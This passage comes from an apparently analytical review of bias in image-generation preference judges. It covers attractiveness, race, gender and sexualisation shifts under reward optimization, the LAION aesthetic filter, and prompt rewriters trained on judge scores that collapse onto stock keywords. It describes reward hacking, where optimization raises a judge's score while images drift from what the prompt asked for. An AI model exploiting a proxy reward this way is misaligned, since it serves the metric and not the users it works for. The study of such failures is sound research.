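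Participants asked to judge aesthetics may reasonably find a portrait more beautiful because the face is beautiful. The fidelity result matters more, because a plain face can be just as sharp and realistic as an attractive one. But "quality" is vague, and some participants may have taken it to include looks.

The difference also seemed larger when the instruction used the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which only looks for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, so I would not put much weight on this result without a larger sample. Participants who took longer showed less of the bias, but this trend was not statistically significant.

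There are two other reasons for caution. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and may have rated a face more generously because they had just put it first. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this. The photographs were also not matched for lighting, make-up or retouching, and a flattering photograph can make the face look more attractive and the picture look better made. None of the photographs was labelled "blurry", but they could still have differed in other ways.

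### How much this could move a leaderboard

Image leaderboards such as LMArena show people pictures from two generators and turn their votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Mannering and colleagues used the rankings from their study to simulate a contest between two teams, one of real photographs and one of generated faces. The scoring again follows the Bradley-Terry rule, but on a different scale. Each team started at 1500 points, and the researchers ran the contest 10,000 times with the comparisons in random order.

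One version used the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated face from each set, with average ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. The other version did the reverse, with averages of 63.5 for the real faces and 53.7 for the generated ones. The table shows the final lead of the more attractive group, calculated from the reported ratings.

| Instruction | Attractive generated faces against plainer real ones | Attractive real faces against plainer generated ones |
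|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | +131 | +24 |
| Both combined | +124 | +12 |

A lead of 124 Elo points means winning about 67% of comparisons, and a lead of 12 means winning about 52%. The leads differ partly because the gap in attractiveness scores was 34 points in one version and only 10 in the other. A straight line fitted to the combined results gives about 3 Elo points per point of attractiveness and puts the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when attractiveness is equal.

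Two results are too few to trust that line very far, but it does raise a problem for Mannering and colleagues' conclusion that attractiveness can outweigh fidelity. They assume that real photographs have higher fidelity than generated ones, but their participants apparently didn't see the real photographs as better. An automatic detector did rate the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but it may rely on traces that people can't see. So the simulation shows that attractive generated faces can beat real photographs, but it is weaker evidence that people overlook visible flaws when a face is attractive.

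The size of the lead also depends on picking faces for their looks. Mannering and colleagues call the contest a constructed scenario, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard. At 3 Elo points per point of attractiveness, a generator whose faces people rated 5 points higher would gain about 15 Elo points on pictures of faces, and much less on a leaderboard where most prompts don't ask for a face. The gain could still decide which of two closely matched generators ranks higher.

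### Edited faces and the judges' scores

Mannering and colleagues then tested the judges. They edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can change one attribute of a picture at a time. They varied each of the 40 attributes labeled in the collection, such as "attractive", "young", "chubby" and "wearing hat". Four random edit strengths per attribute gave 16,000 images. Seven judges scored them all, and the judges that read text received the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely each judge's score followed the strength of an edit.

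| Judge | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| LAION predictor | not in its top five | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
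| CLIP | not in its top five | heavy make-up −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

Of the 40 attributes, "Attractive" had the strongest correlation with scores for four of the five preference models. The strength of the edit accounts for nearly half of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores (a correlation of 0.68), but only 9% of the variation in ImageReward's.

CLIP and the LAION predictor were meant as controls that had not learned from human preferences. CLIP is a good control because PickScore and HPSv2.1 are retrained versions of it, and CLIP itself shows no such pattern. But the LAION predictor was trained on people's ratings of how much they liked pictures, so it is not a good control for learning from human preferences. Its fifth-strongest correlation has a magnitude of 0.31, so its correlation with "attractive" could be as high as ImageReward's. Learning from human ratings therefore doesn't always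 produce a strong preference for attractive faces.

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's low correlation comes from its instructions, which contain the least about personal taste. This explanation fits the difference between the two instructions in their user study. But ImageReward also differs from the other judges in its architecture and prompts. Comparing finished judges can't separate these causes, but training the same model twice, once on labels from each instruction, could isolate the effect of the instructions.

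Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with no caption, with a caption that named the edited attribute, and with a caption that a language model wrote for each image. The language model's captions generally lowered the correlation with "attractive" but eliminated it only for ImageReward. A longer description probably gives the judge more to check against the picture, so looks affect the score less.

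Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit towards "attractive" may also change the skin texture or the light, so they also tested HPSv3 on real, unedited photographs. The other preference models learned only from generated images, so real photographs would be unfamiliar to them. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces rated for beauty from 1 to 5. They also fitted a regression that predicts the HPSv3 score from all 40 CelebA-HQ attributes, and raised a penalty that forces out the less useful ones. "Attractive" stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25.

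A correlation of 0.35 is real but modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation in scores. The correlation was higher for the edited faces, partly because little else varied between them.

In one example, the bias outweighed visible flaws. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, drew "an attractive face" with misshapen irises, odd teeth and over-smooth skin. GPT-Image-2, a much newer generator, received a blurred copy and redrew it as an unattractive face without obvious flaws. All four judges that Mannering and colleagues show scored the older generator's picture higher against the caption "a photo of a face". PickScore gave it 20.52 and the newer picture 20.03, which corresponds to a 62% chance of the older one being preferred. However, this is a single pair that they chose as an illustration.

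### Optimising a picture of an unattractive face

To see what these scores do to a generator's output, Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, the method of adjusting a picture's starting noise instead of the generator's weights. Each step changes the noise ε as follows:

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p) ]

G(ε, p) is the picture the generator makes from noise ε for prompt p, and R is the judge's score for it. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the noise that raises the total in brackets fastest. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on, η sets the step size, and λ sets the weight of the judge's score.

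Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 as the judge and "a photo of an unattractive face" as the prompt. They ran 20 steps on 5,000 images per generator and measured attractiveness with a separate network that predicts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Attractiveness before | Attractiveness after | HPSv2.1 before | HPSv2.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
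| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

PixArt-α followed the prompt until it was optimized for a higher HPSv2.1 score. This is reward hacking, because the score rose while the image moved away from what the prompt asked for. HPSv2.1 also barely beat chance in the tests with unattractive images, so its failure here is not surprising.

Part of the problem may be that HPSv2.1 hardly distinguishes "unattractive" from "attractive", since one word contains the other. But that can't be the whole problem, because attractiveness also rose with the prompt "a photo of a face" in a second test by Mannering and colleagues, which used 100 images for each of three prompts and 50 steps. According to an automatic classifier, 61 faces across the three prompts changed from male to female, and 3 changed from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

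Training a generator's weights had similar effects. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 for three epochs raised predicted attractiveness, as did training a small generator of celebrity faces on PickScore. The celebrity generator's faces also became younger and more feminine, and non-white faces often became white.

The attractiveness predictor is not fully reliable. On CelebA photographs that it had not trained on, its yes-or-no answers matched the attractiveness label 81% of the time. Random errors at that rate would not move an average over 5,000 images from 0.15 to 0.87. A systematic error could exaggerate the change, for example if the predictor responds to smooth skin or uniform lighting, which optimisation may also add. Its labels come from particular groups of annotators, and the CelebA labels also define "attractive" in the editing test, so the two results are less independent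 than they look. The rise for PixArt-α is still too large to dismiss, and it is also visible in Mannering and colleagues' sample pictures. Every picture in the study is a face, so the results can't show whether raters and judges share a similar bias towards vivid colour or glossy surfaces.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. They argue that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't mention it, they replace the judge's score S with

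Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose β₀ and β₁ to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. λ balances the two terms and is unrelated to the λ in ReNO.

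They made 10,000 images of people with each of five generators, fitted the correction on 1,000 and tested it on the other 9,000. When HPSv3 scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 pairings of four judges with five generators, the correlations started between 0.07 and 0.35, and none ended above 0.11. In the HPSv3 example, the correction changes the score by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of attractiveness, so most scores change only a little.

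This result is expected, because subtracting the right multiple of A always removes a linear correlation with A on the images used to fit it. Mannering and colleagues don't test whether the new scores agree more closely with people's judgments of quality. In generated pictures, a face with a melted ear or crossed eyes is usually both unattractive and badly drawn, so removing everything that goes with attractiveness could also remove some of the penalty for real defects.

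The correction also has to be fitted separately for each judge and generator, and it carries over the attractiveness predictor's errors. If a developer trained a generator on the corrected score, the generator might learn to exploit the predictor too. Mannering and colleagues consider the instructions' effect on raters the more durable finding, because a correction applied afterwards leaves the preference data unchanged.

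### Nudity, race and gender under optimisation

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied ReNO to a wider range of judges and looked at what else in the picture changed. They optimised images from three fast generators for PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, the LAION predictor and CLIP. They also included a baseline called Incompression, which rewards only fine detail. Incompression is not trained on data, so any change to the people in images optimised for it comes from the generator and the optimisation, not from a judge's learned preferences.

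The test for sexualisation used prompts that described ordinary scenes, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". An automatic classifier flagged pictures with sexual content before and after optimisation. With PickScore, the share of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The visible share of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of any judge on both measures. ImageReward and the LAION predictor produced a similar gap between women and men in flagged pictures, but only with one of the generators.

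PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users who typed their own prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite a study that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. PickScore's preference for nudity may come from those users' choices, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

The test for race used prompts that don't specify it, such as "a photo of a doctor". Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, say, an Asian female doctor from that prompt. Then they optimised the noise and classified the person's race again. The table shows how many people of each group the classifier then labelled White, with averages calculated from the three groups.

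| Judge | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 81% | 64% | 76% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% | 21% |
| LAION predictor | 16% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| Incompression (baseline) | 15% | 10% | 33% | 20% |

The ranking of judges from more to less biased depends on the bias measured. On race, HPSv2 and ImageReward are far above the baseline, while PickScore and the LAION predictor are about level with it. The judge that did worst on nudity is therefore among the least biased on race, and ImageReward, the preference model least influenced by attractive faces, is among the most biased.

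As a check, the optimisation was run backwards to lower the score, and 16% of White people became Black with HPSv2, compared with 1% under Incompression. The classifier may be a weak point, because it compares CLIP embeddings with those of portraits from a face database, and a change of style could shift those embeddings. But style could explain the gap between 89% and 20% only if the shift depended on the judge. The samples are also uneven, with 461 Black people but only 78 Latino people.

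ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP more than 26%. Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 mostly changed men into women, so the direction probably depends on both the judge and the prompt. For example, the prompt "a photo of a doctor" may favor men, while "a photo of an attractive face" may favor women.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, to find out what drives these changes. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the text was a negative word like "dishonest". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people higher than those of Black people for positive descriptions and lower for negative ones.

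When the text named an occupation, the judges gave higher scores to pictures of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The effect was weaker in pictures that showed a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because those details gave the judges better evidence of the occupation. Some of the pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so they are not perfectly matched.

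Part of the judges' racial bias must come from captions and pictures on the web, because CLIP was not trained on human preferences yet moved 36% of non-White people to White, well above the baseline. HPSv2, a version of CLIP retrained on human choices, moved 89%, which suggests that the retraining added much more bias. The judge could have learned this even if its raters had no preference for White people. If the generators that made the training images drew White people more convincingly, raters who cared only about quality would have picked those images more often. Mannering and colleagues' user study shows a bias in the raters themselves, but there is no equivalent study for race.

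### What the LAION predictor keeps

The LAION predictor looks fairly harmless in that table, but its main use is to decide which pictures a generator learns from. Taylor and colleagues studied what it keeps. They compared the roughly 1.2 billion web images that score at least 4.5 with the small set that scores at least 6.5, using captions as a guide to the content. Their measure is pointwise mutual information:

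PMI = log( P(word | score ≥ 6.5) / P(word) )

It is positive if a word appears more often in the captions of high-scoring images than in the whole collection, and negative if the word appears less often.

Of all the terms tested, mentions of women were the most over-represented in captions, while mentions of men and LGBTQ people were under-represented. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, and mentions of Jews and Muslims were under-represented. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions in the top set, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9. Word counts miss people whom the captions don't describe, and they can include unrelated uses of a word, such as "white" describing a wall.

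The top set also draws about 52% of its images from 25 domains, compared with 36% for the larger set. Many of these domains are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

Taylor and colleagues next ran the predictor on art. Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, mostly landscapes by Hokusai and Hiroshige. Nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections scored that high. Taylor and colleagues see this as an "imperial gaze", a Western standard of taste that the predictor applies to all art.

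The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from. This explanation is simpler than a preference for Western art and fits the museum's numbers at least as well. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, with 1 image out of 37,709 above 6.5. The department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania had a median of 4.71, with none out of 6,191. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western canon, had the lowest median of all, at 4.29. Taylor and colleagues also mention this possibility. The filter would still be unfair, because a collection that consists mostly of objects loses nearly everything.

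The bias towards realism is clearer. On WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western paintings, the predictor scored 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, at 6.5 or higher. It scored only 1 of 762 works by Picasso that high, and none of the 479 by Dalí or the 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues also describe a "male gaze", based on the captions about women. The art results fit that description less well, since only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher.

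Much of this matches the people who supplied the ratings. The contest photographs, about 60% of the predictor's training images, come from an English-language site and average 210 votes each. A group of 294 AI enthusiasts rated the generated images, and the 50 most active gave 87% of those ratings. Only 18 volunteers rated the logos. Most of the generated images and logos had only one rating. Taylor and colleagues found that Schuhmann also used his own taste to decide how to weight the three sets.

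In the contests, voters scored photographs against a set theme, so a 6 for "fear" and a 6 for "skyscapes" don't mean the same thing. Photographs on negative themes tended to get lower scores. The predictor isn't given the theme, so it can only learn to give frightening pictures lower scores.

### Averaged taste and the "AI look"

Krea, a company that makes image generators, argues that pooling people's tastes is the problem. Its generator FLUX Krea handled requests for unattractive images better than FLUX.1-dev did, and *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Krea thinks large and varied data help with things that have a right answer, such as anatomy and rendered text, but says that mixing aesthetic tastes is "almost adversarial". If one user loves high fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings, pooling their tastes gives "a marginal preference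 distribution which is not biased enough to make either party happy."

Here is an invented example of how this could happen under the Bradley-Terry rule. Suppose the first user values fashion photographs at 2, drawings at −2 and a generic polished picture at 0.5. The second user values drawings at 2, fashion photographs at −2 and the generic picture at 0.5. Against a fashion photograph, the generic picture wins 18% of the time with the first user and 92% with the second, or 55% overall. It also wins 55% of the time against a drawing. A judge trained on the pooled choices gives the generic picture the highest score, although it is neither user's favourite.

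The generic picture is a sensible compromise if both users have to receive the same image. Using that score for every request causes problems, as does optimising until the generator produces little else. Training on one taste instead, as Krea did, suits people who share it but leaves others worse off unless they can ask for something different.

According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, which summarises Krea's own account, the company found that public preference data often led to symmetrical compositions, soft textures and blandness. It instead used fewer than a million carefully chosen images. Krea sells image generation, so it has a commercial interest in favouring its own data, and it seems to have published no experiment that varies only the mix of tastes in the data.

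Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from the company that released the model with Krea, says the model beats earlier open generators in human preference tests. This claim counts against the theory that pooled taste favours the AI look, because a generator built to avoid that look should then do worse. Perhaps people are tired of the look, or perhaps the judges exaggerate a preference that was mild in the raters.

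The company's later *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how the company collects ratings. For Krea 2, it used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, because aesthetic filters may reject deliberate blur. All the human comparisons in its preference training came from people inside the company who knew the model's habits. The company still trains its aesthetic judge with the Bradley-Terry rule, so the main change is whose choices the judge is trained on.

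Lee and colleagues also report high saturation and texture problems in early versions of the model, before any training on preferences. A small set of hand-picked images helped fix these problems. The team had kept AI-generated pictures out of the early training data and had not favoured images with high aesthetic scores, so at least some of the oversaturated look can appear without any influence from human raters or judges.

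## Prompt rewriters trained on judge scores

Users found quality keywords by trial and error, and a prompt rewriter can learn to add them automatically. It turns the user's prompt x into a new prompt y, and training makes y more likely if a judge gives the resulting image a high score. The generator's weights are frozen, so the rewriter can only steer it towards images it could already make. The judge is usually given x rather than y, so the added words can affect the score only through the image.

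### Promptist and its reward

Hao, Chi and colleagues introduced Promptist, an early rewriter of this kind, in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). Promptist is based on GPT-2, a small language model, and writes prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The first training stage is imitation. Hao and colleagues collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website where people search for AI images and their prompts. They made plainer versions of each prompt, for instance by cutting the style terms, and trained GPT-2 to turn the plain versions back into the original. This stage teaches the rewriter what users tend to add and uses no judge scores.

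The second stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = [A(image from y) − A(image from x)] + min(20 × CLIP(x, image from y) − 5.6, 0) − 0.2 × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

A is the LAION aesthetic predictor, so the first term is the gain in aesthetic score over the user's own prompt. The second term measures relevance to that prompt. The third is a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the imitation stage. π(y|x) is the probability that the rewriter turns x into y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning.

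The relevance term is capped. It reaches 0 when the CLIP cosine is 5.6 / 20 = 0.28, and it stays there however much better the match gets. Below 0.28, each loss of 0.01 costs 0.2 points, which a gain of 0.2 on the aesthetic predictor buys back. Here are four invented rewrites of one prompt, leaving out the KL term:

| Rewrite | CLIP | Aesthetic gain | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
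| A | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.26 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Rewrite B matches the prompt much better than A but gets no extra reward for the better match, because past the cap only a more attractive image raises the score. D matches the prompt worst of all and still ties for first place, because its visual appeal more than offsets the penalty.

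Hao and colleagues chose the cap so that once a picture was relevant enough, the rewriter could focus on aesthetics. During training, very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the user's prompt was short. To prevent this, the researchers drew a random maximum length between 15 and 75 tokens at each step.

### What Promptist adds

In the examples Hao and colleagues show, Promptist keeps the user's words and appends a list of keywords. To "Several railroad tracks with one train passing by", it adds "hyperdetailed, artstation, cgsociety, 8 k". To a prompt about a rabbit in a space suit, it adds "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". The list for a roof wet from the rain is longer and includes "intricate", "digital painting", "concept art" and "sharp focus". All four rewrites contain "artstation".

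Some of these terms, such as "digital painting", change the medium as well as adding polish, and someone who typed a sentence about a wet roof may well have wanted a photograph. Hao and colleagues trace this to the Lexica prompts, most of which name an artist and lead to artwork rather than realistic photographs. They think reinforcement learning can reduce the bias, but the examples come from the finished rewriter, which had already been through that training.

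### How much came from imitation

A year later, *NeuroPrompts* (Rosenman, Lal and Howard, 2023) used the same two stages with a different judge. Its reward is the PickScore of the image from the rewritten prompt minus that of the image from the plain one. It also forces the trained rewriter to use at least one keyword from each of six lists, including a list of "boosters" such as "octane render", "8k" and "trending on artstation".

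Both papers report scores for a version trained only by imitation, which shows roughly what each stage contributed. The aesthetic scores in the table come from LAION predictors, and the prompts come from two different samples of DiffusionDB.

| Prompt | Promptist: aesthetic score | Promptist: CLIP | NeuroPrompts: aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.47 | 0.28 | 5.64 |
| Written by a user, with keywords | 5.87 | 0.26 | 5.92 |
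| Rewriter, imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 | 6.02 |
| Rewriter after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 | 6.22 |
| The same, with forced keywords | | | 6.27 |

For Promptist, imitating users accounted for 0.68 of the 0.79 points gained over the plain prompt, or 86%. For NeuroPrompts, it accounted for 0.38 of the 0.58 points gained before forced keywords were added, or about two thirds. So most of the rise in aesthetic score came from imitation and would have occurred without training on a judge. The forced keywords added only 0.05, probably because the rewriter was already using similar ones.

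CLIP's lower scores for the rewritten prompts fit its usual drop on keyword-rich images. They also put Promptist's average picture below the cap, where relevance should still affect the reward. Yet the extra reward from reinforcement learning seems to have come entirely from the aesthetic score. On the DiffusionDB prompts, reinforcement learning raised the total reward, excluding the KL term, by 0.07 over imitation, while the aesthetic score rose by 0.11. If both figures describe the same images, the relevance term must have fallen slightly, even though the average CLIP score rounds to a higher value. This can happen because of the cap, since a picture whose CLIP score climbs from 0.30 to 0.33 raises the average without increasing the reward.

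Reinforcement learning helped more on prompts unlike those in the imitation data. On COCO captions, imitation alone raised the total reward by 0.28, and the full training raised it by 0.48.

One result in NeuroPrompts favours the second stage, which used PickScore as the reward. The LAION score also rose, by 0.20 over imitation, so the rewriter had not just found a quirk of PickScore. PickScore gives the image from the rewritten prompt a 60% chance of beating the image from the plain one. The formula doesn't make clear whether PickScore was computed with the plain prompt or the rewritten one, and using the rewritten one could favour the new image. Rosenman and colleagues used no human raters.

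### Collapse onto a few phrases

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, noticed that Promptist keeps appending nearly the same words. One frequent addition starts with "highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art, sharp focus" and ends with the names of the artists Greg Rutkowski and Alphonse Mucha.

Yun and colleagues tested how much the rewriter contributed by replacing it with a rule that adds the rewriter's most common endings to any prompt. Each method produced 16 rewrites per prompt, and the table shows the reward of the best one, calculated using Promptist's formula without the KL term. PAG is the alternative they propose.

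| Method | Lexica | DiffusionDB | COCO | Short ChatGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Promptist | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Pasted endings | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| PAG | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The rule beat Promptist on the two sets of plain descriptions and came close on the other two. A rewriter that adapted its additions to each prompt ought to beat a fixed list on all four, so Promptist probably adapted them very little.

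Not every list works. Hao and colleagues had tried six fixed sets of three common tags on COCO captions. "Illustration, smooth, octane render" raised the reward from −0.38 to −0.33, and "highly detailed, elegant, smooth" lowered it to −0.41, while Promptist reached 0.10. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because taking the best of 16 rewrites inflates a score. Still, the endings Yun and colleagues pasted were longer and came from Promptist's own output, so reinforcement learning may have found a good list that anyone can copy.

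The collapse also happened with other judges. Yun and colleagues measured diversity as the average cosine distance between the 16 rewrites, where 0 means they are all the same. Diversity was 0.14 after imitation. Training with Promptist's method cut it to 0.02 on ImageReward and 0.03 on HPSv2. Each judge led to its own stock phrase. For a kitchen counter full of dishes, the original reward gave "intricate, elegant, highly detailed", ImageReward gave "by Greg Rutkowski and James Gurney", and HPSv2 gave "digital painting, artstation, concept art". All of these look like phrases users already wrote, so the judge mainly affected which imitated phrases survived.

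With HPSv2, the collapse didn't even raise the reward, which ended at −0.05, compared with 0.01 for the imitation-only version. Yun and colleagues had kept the training settings from the original reward, which may not suit a score with a much smaller range.

They blame the collapse on reward maximisation, which I think is only part of the explanation. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible rewriter doesn't put everything on one phrase. It follows

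p(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(score / β)

With Promptist's β of 0.2, if one rewrite scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.7 from the imitation stage. PAG aims at the same kind of distribution, but its β of 0.05 raises that factor to e⁴ ≈ 55. PAG should therefore produce less diverse rewrites than Promptist, yet its diversity on COCO is 0.32 against Promptist's 0.07. The difference must come largely from the training process rather than the target. In support of this, Yun and colleagues found that a simpler version of PAG also collapsed until they periodically reset part of the network and replayed high-scoring examples.

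PAG's lead in reward also calls for some caution, because picking the best of 16 helps a method whose rewrites differ. Sixteen copies of one prompt would leave little to choose from. The images differ less than the prompts do, with image diversity on COCO at 0.21 for PAG and 0.19 for Promptist.

In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the collapse by changing the reward. Their method, DARS, divides each picture's reward by the number of similar pictures in the same batch, counting near neighbours fractionally. Suppose three nearly identical pictures have a reward of 3 each and a different one has a reward of 2. The division reduces the first three rewards to 1 each and leaves the fourth at 2, so training favours the unusual rewrite.

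They compare DARS with plain GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that grades each rewrite against others of the same prompt. They measure variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different items in a set. A set of 64 rewrites would score 1 if they were all identical and 64 if they had nothing in common. The reward in this table combines the LAION predictor with CLIP.

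| Rewriter | Vendi score of 64 rewrites, COCO | Lexica | PickScore, COCO | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | | | 21.53 | 20.91 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 1.01 | 1.04 | 20.92 | 20.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DARS | 1.43 | 1.67 | 20.80 | 20.37 |
| GPT-2, GRPO | 1.09 | 1.18 | 20.87 | 20.43 |
| GPT-2, DARS | 1.63 | 1.78 | 20.68 | 20.26 |

With GRPO, 64 attempts produced practically the same rewrite. DARS helps, but its diversity score of 1.4 to 1.8 is still low, even though rewrites of one prompt share its content and so can't score anywhere near 64. The GRPO baseline is also an extreme case, because its KL penalty had a weight of 0.000000001, so almost nothing held the rewriter near its starting point.

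### A real improvement or a hack?

Collapse is reward hacking only if people disagree with the judge. If everyone likes pictures made from prompts containing "concept art", a rewriter that always adds the phrase is dull but useful. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) treats a rising score as a hack if people judge the images to be worse or see undesirable patterns in them.

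Some evidence suggests the improvement is real. Three annotators in Hao and colleagues' study compared images from plain and rewritten prompts, and generally preferred those from the rewritten prompts. Pavlichenko and Ustalov's crowd workers also liked pictures made with keywords. In both studies people judged which pictures looked better, so neither shows whether a user who wanted a photograph of a wet roof would be happy with a painting.

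Hao and colleagues' other finding is harder to interpret: "Compared with manually engineered prompts, optimized prompts yield less gain over user input." Read literally, this says that people preferred the manually engineered keyword prompts to Promptist's, although the aesthetic predictor scored Promptist's higher, at 6.26 versus 5.87. That would mean that part of Promptist's extra score reflected nothing people valued. But the sentence may only mean that Promptist's lead over the keyword prompts was smaller than its lead over plain user input, which would be consistent with the predictor's scores. Hao and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures quality "to some extent" and that including human feedback in the reward would be better.

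Scores from judges outside the reward are weaker evidence than human ratings, but they can show when a gain is specific to one judge. In NeuroPrompts, training on PickScore also raised the LAION score, but in Shekhawat and colleagues' experiments, training on the LAION predictor and CLIP lowered PickScore below its value for the plain prompt. By the Bradley-Terry rule, the average PickScore gap on COCO gives the GRPO rewriters' pictures only a 34% or 35% chance of winning against the plain ones. HPSv2 also fell, from 0.26 to 0.23. Shekhawat and colleagues say that DARS keeps image quality without significant loss. That is fair in comparison with GRPO, but both methods do worse than leaving the prompt alone.

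Part of the reason may be their reward, which is

e^(aesthetic gain) × CLIP, or 0 if CLIP is 0.2 or less

A picture whose CLIP score falls from 0.27 to just above 0.20 loses about a quarter of its reward, which an aesthetic gain of 0.3 offsets because e^0.3 = 1.35. Under Promptist's formula, offsetting the same fall would take an aesthetic gain of 1.4 points. The other reward used with DARS ignores aesthetics and gives 1 to any picture that scores above 0.2 on CLIP. With this reward, DARS lowered the average CLIP score to between 0.21 and 0.23, just above the threshold.

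I think the keywords did make images look better, at least on the old Stable Diffusion models in these studies, and most of that improvement came from imitation. The case for hacking is stronger for what reinforcement learning adds, particularly with a loose relevance term and a very small KL penalty. A direct test would be to ask people to compare images from the imitation-only rewriter with images from the one also trained by reinforcement learning, on both looks and fit to the prompt.

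### Rewriters scored by vision-language models

Newer rewriters are often trained on scores from a VLM. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), VILA-1.5-8B writes several candidate prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from them, and VILA-1.5-8B then grades the images. Training makes the best-graded candidate more likely relative to the worst, and the cycle repeats.

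The VLM grades each picture on aesthetics, how much people would like it for the prompt, and relevance, meaning whether it shows the right objects in the right number and arrangement. Yang and colleagues want to avoid the biases of trained aesthetic models. I doubt they fully do, because they first used examples from Pick-a-Pic and an aesthetics dataset to train the VLM to grade, and kept only answers that agreed with the datasets' labels. The same VLM also rewrites the prompts, so if it favors glossy pictures, it can learn to write prompts that produce them and then give them high scores.

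Other rewriters aim at content. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises rewrites that only add style, and trains Qwen2.5-3B to reason about the scene's layout before it writes the prompt. The image part of the reward gives equal weight to ImageReward and to GPT-4V, a VLM that checks visual quality and how well the image matches the prompt. The rewriter also earns a point for keeping the prompt between 15 and 77 tokens. The paper tests the rewriter on GenEval, which also checks object positions and was not used in the reward.

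| Prompts for FLUX.1-dev | GenEval overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
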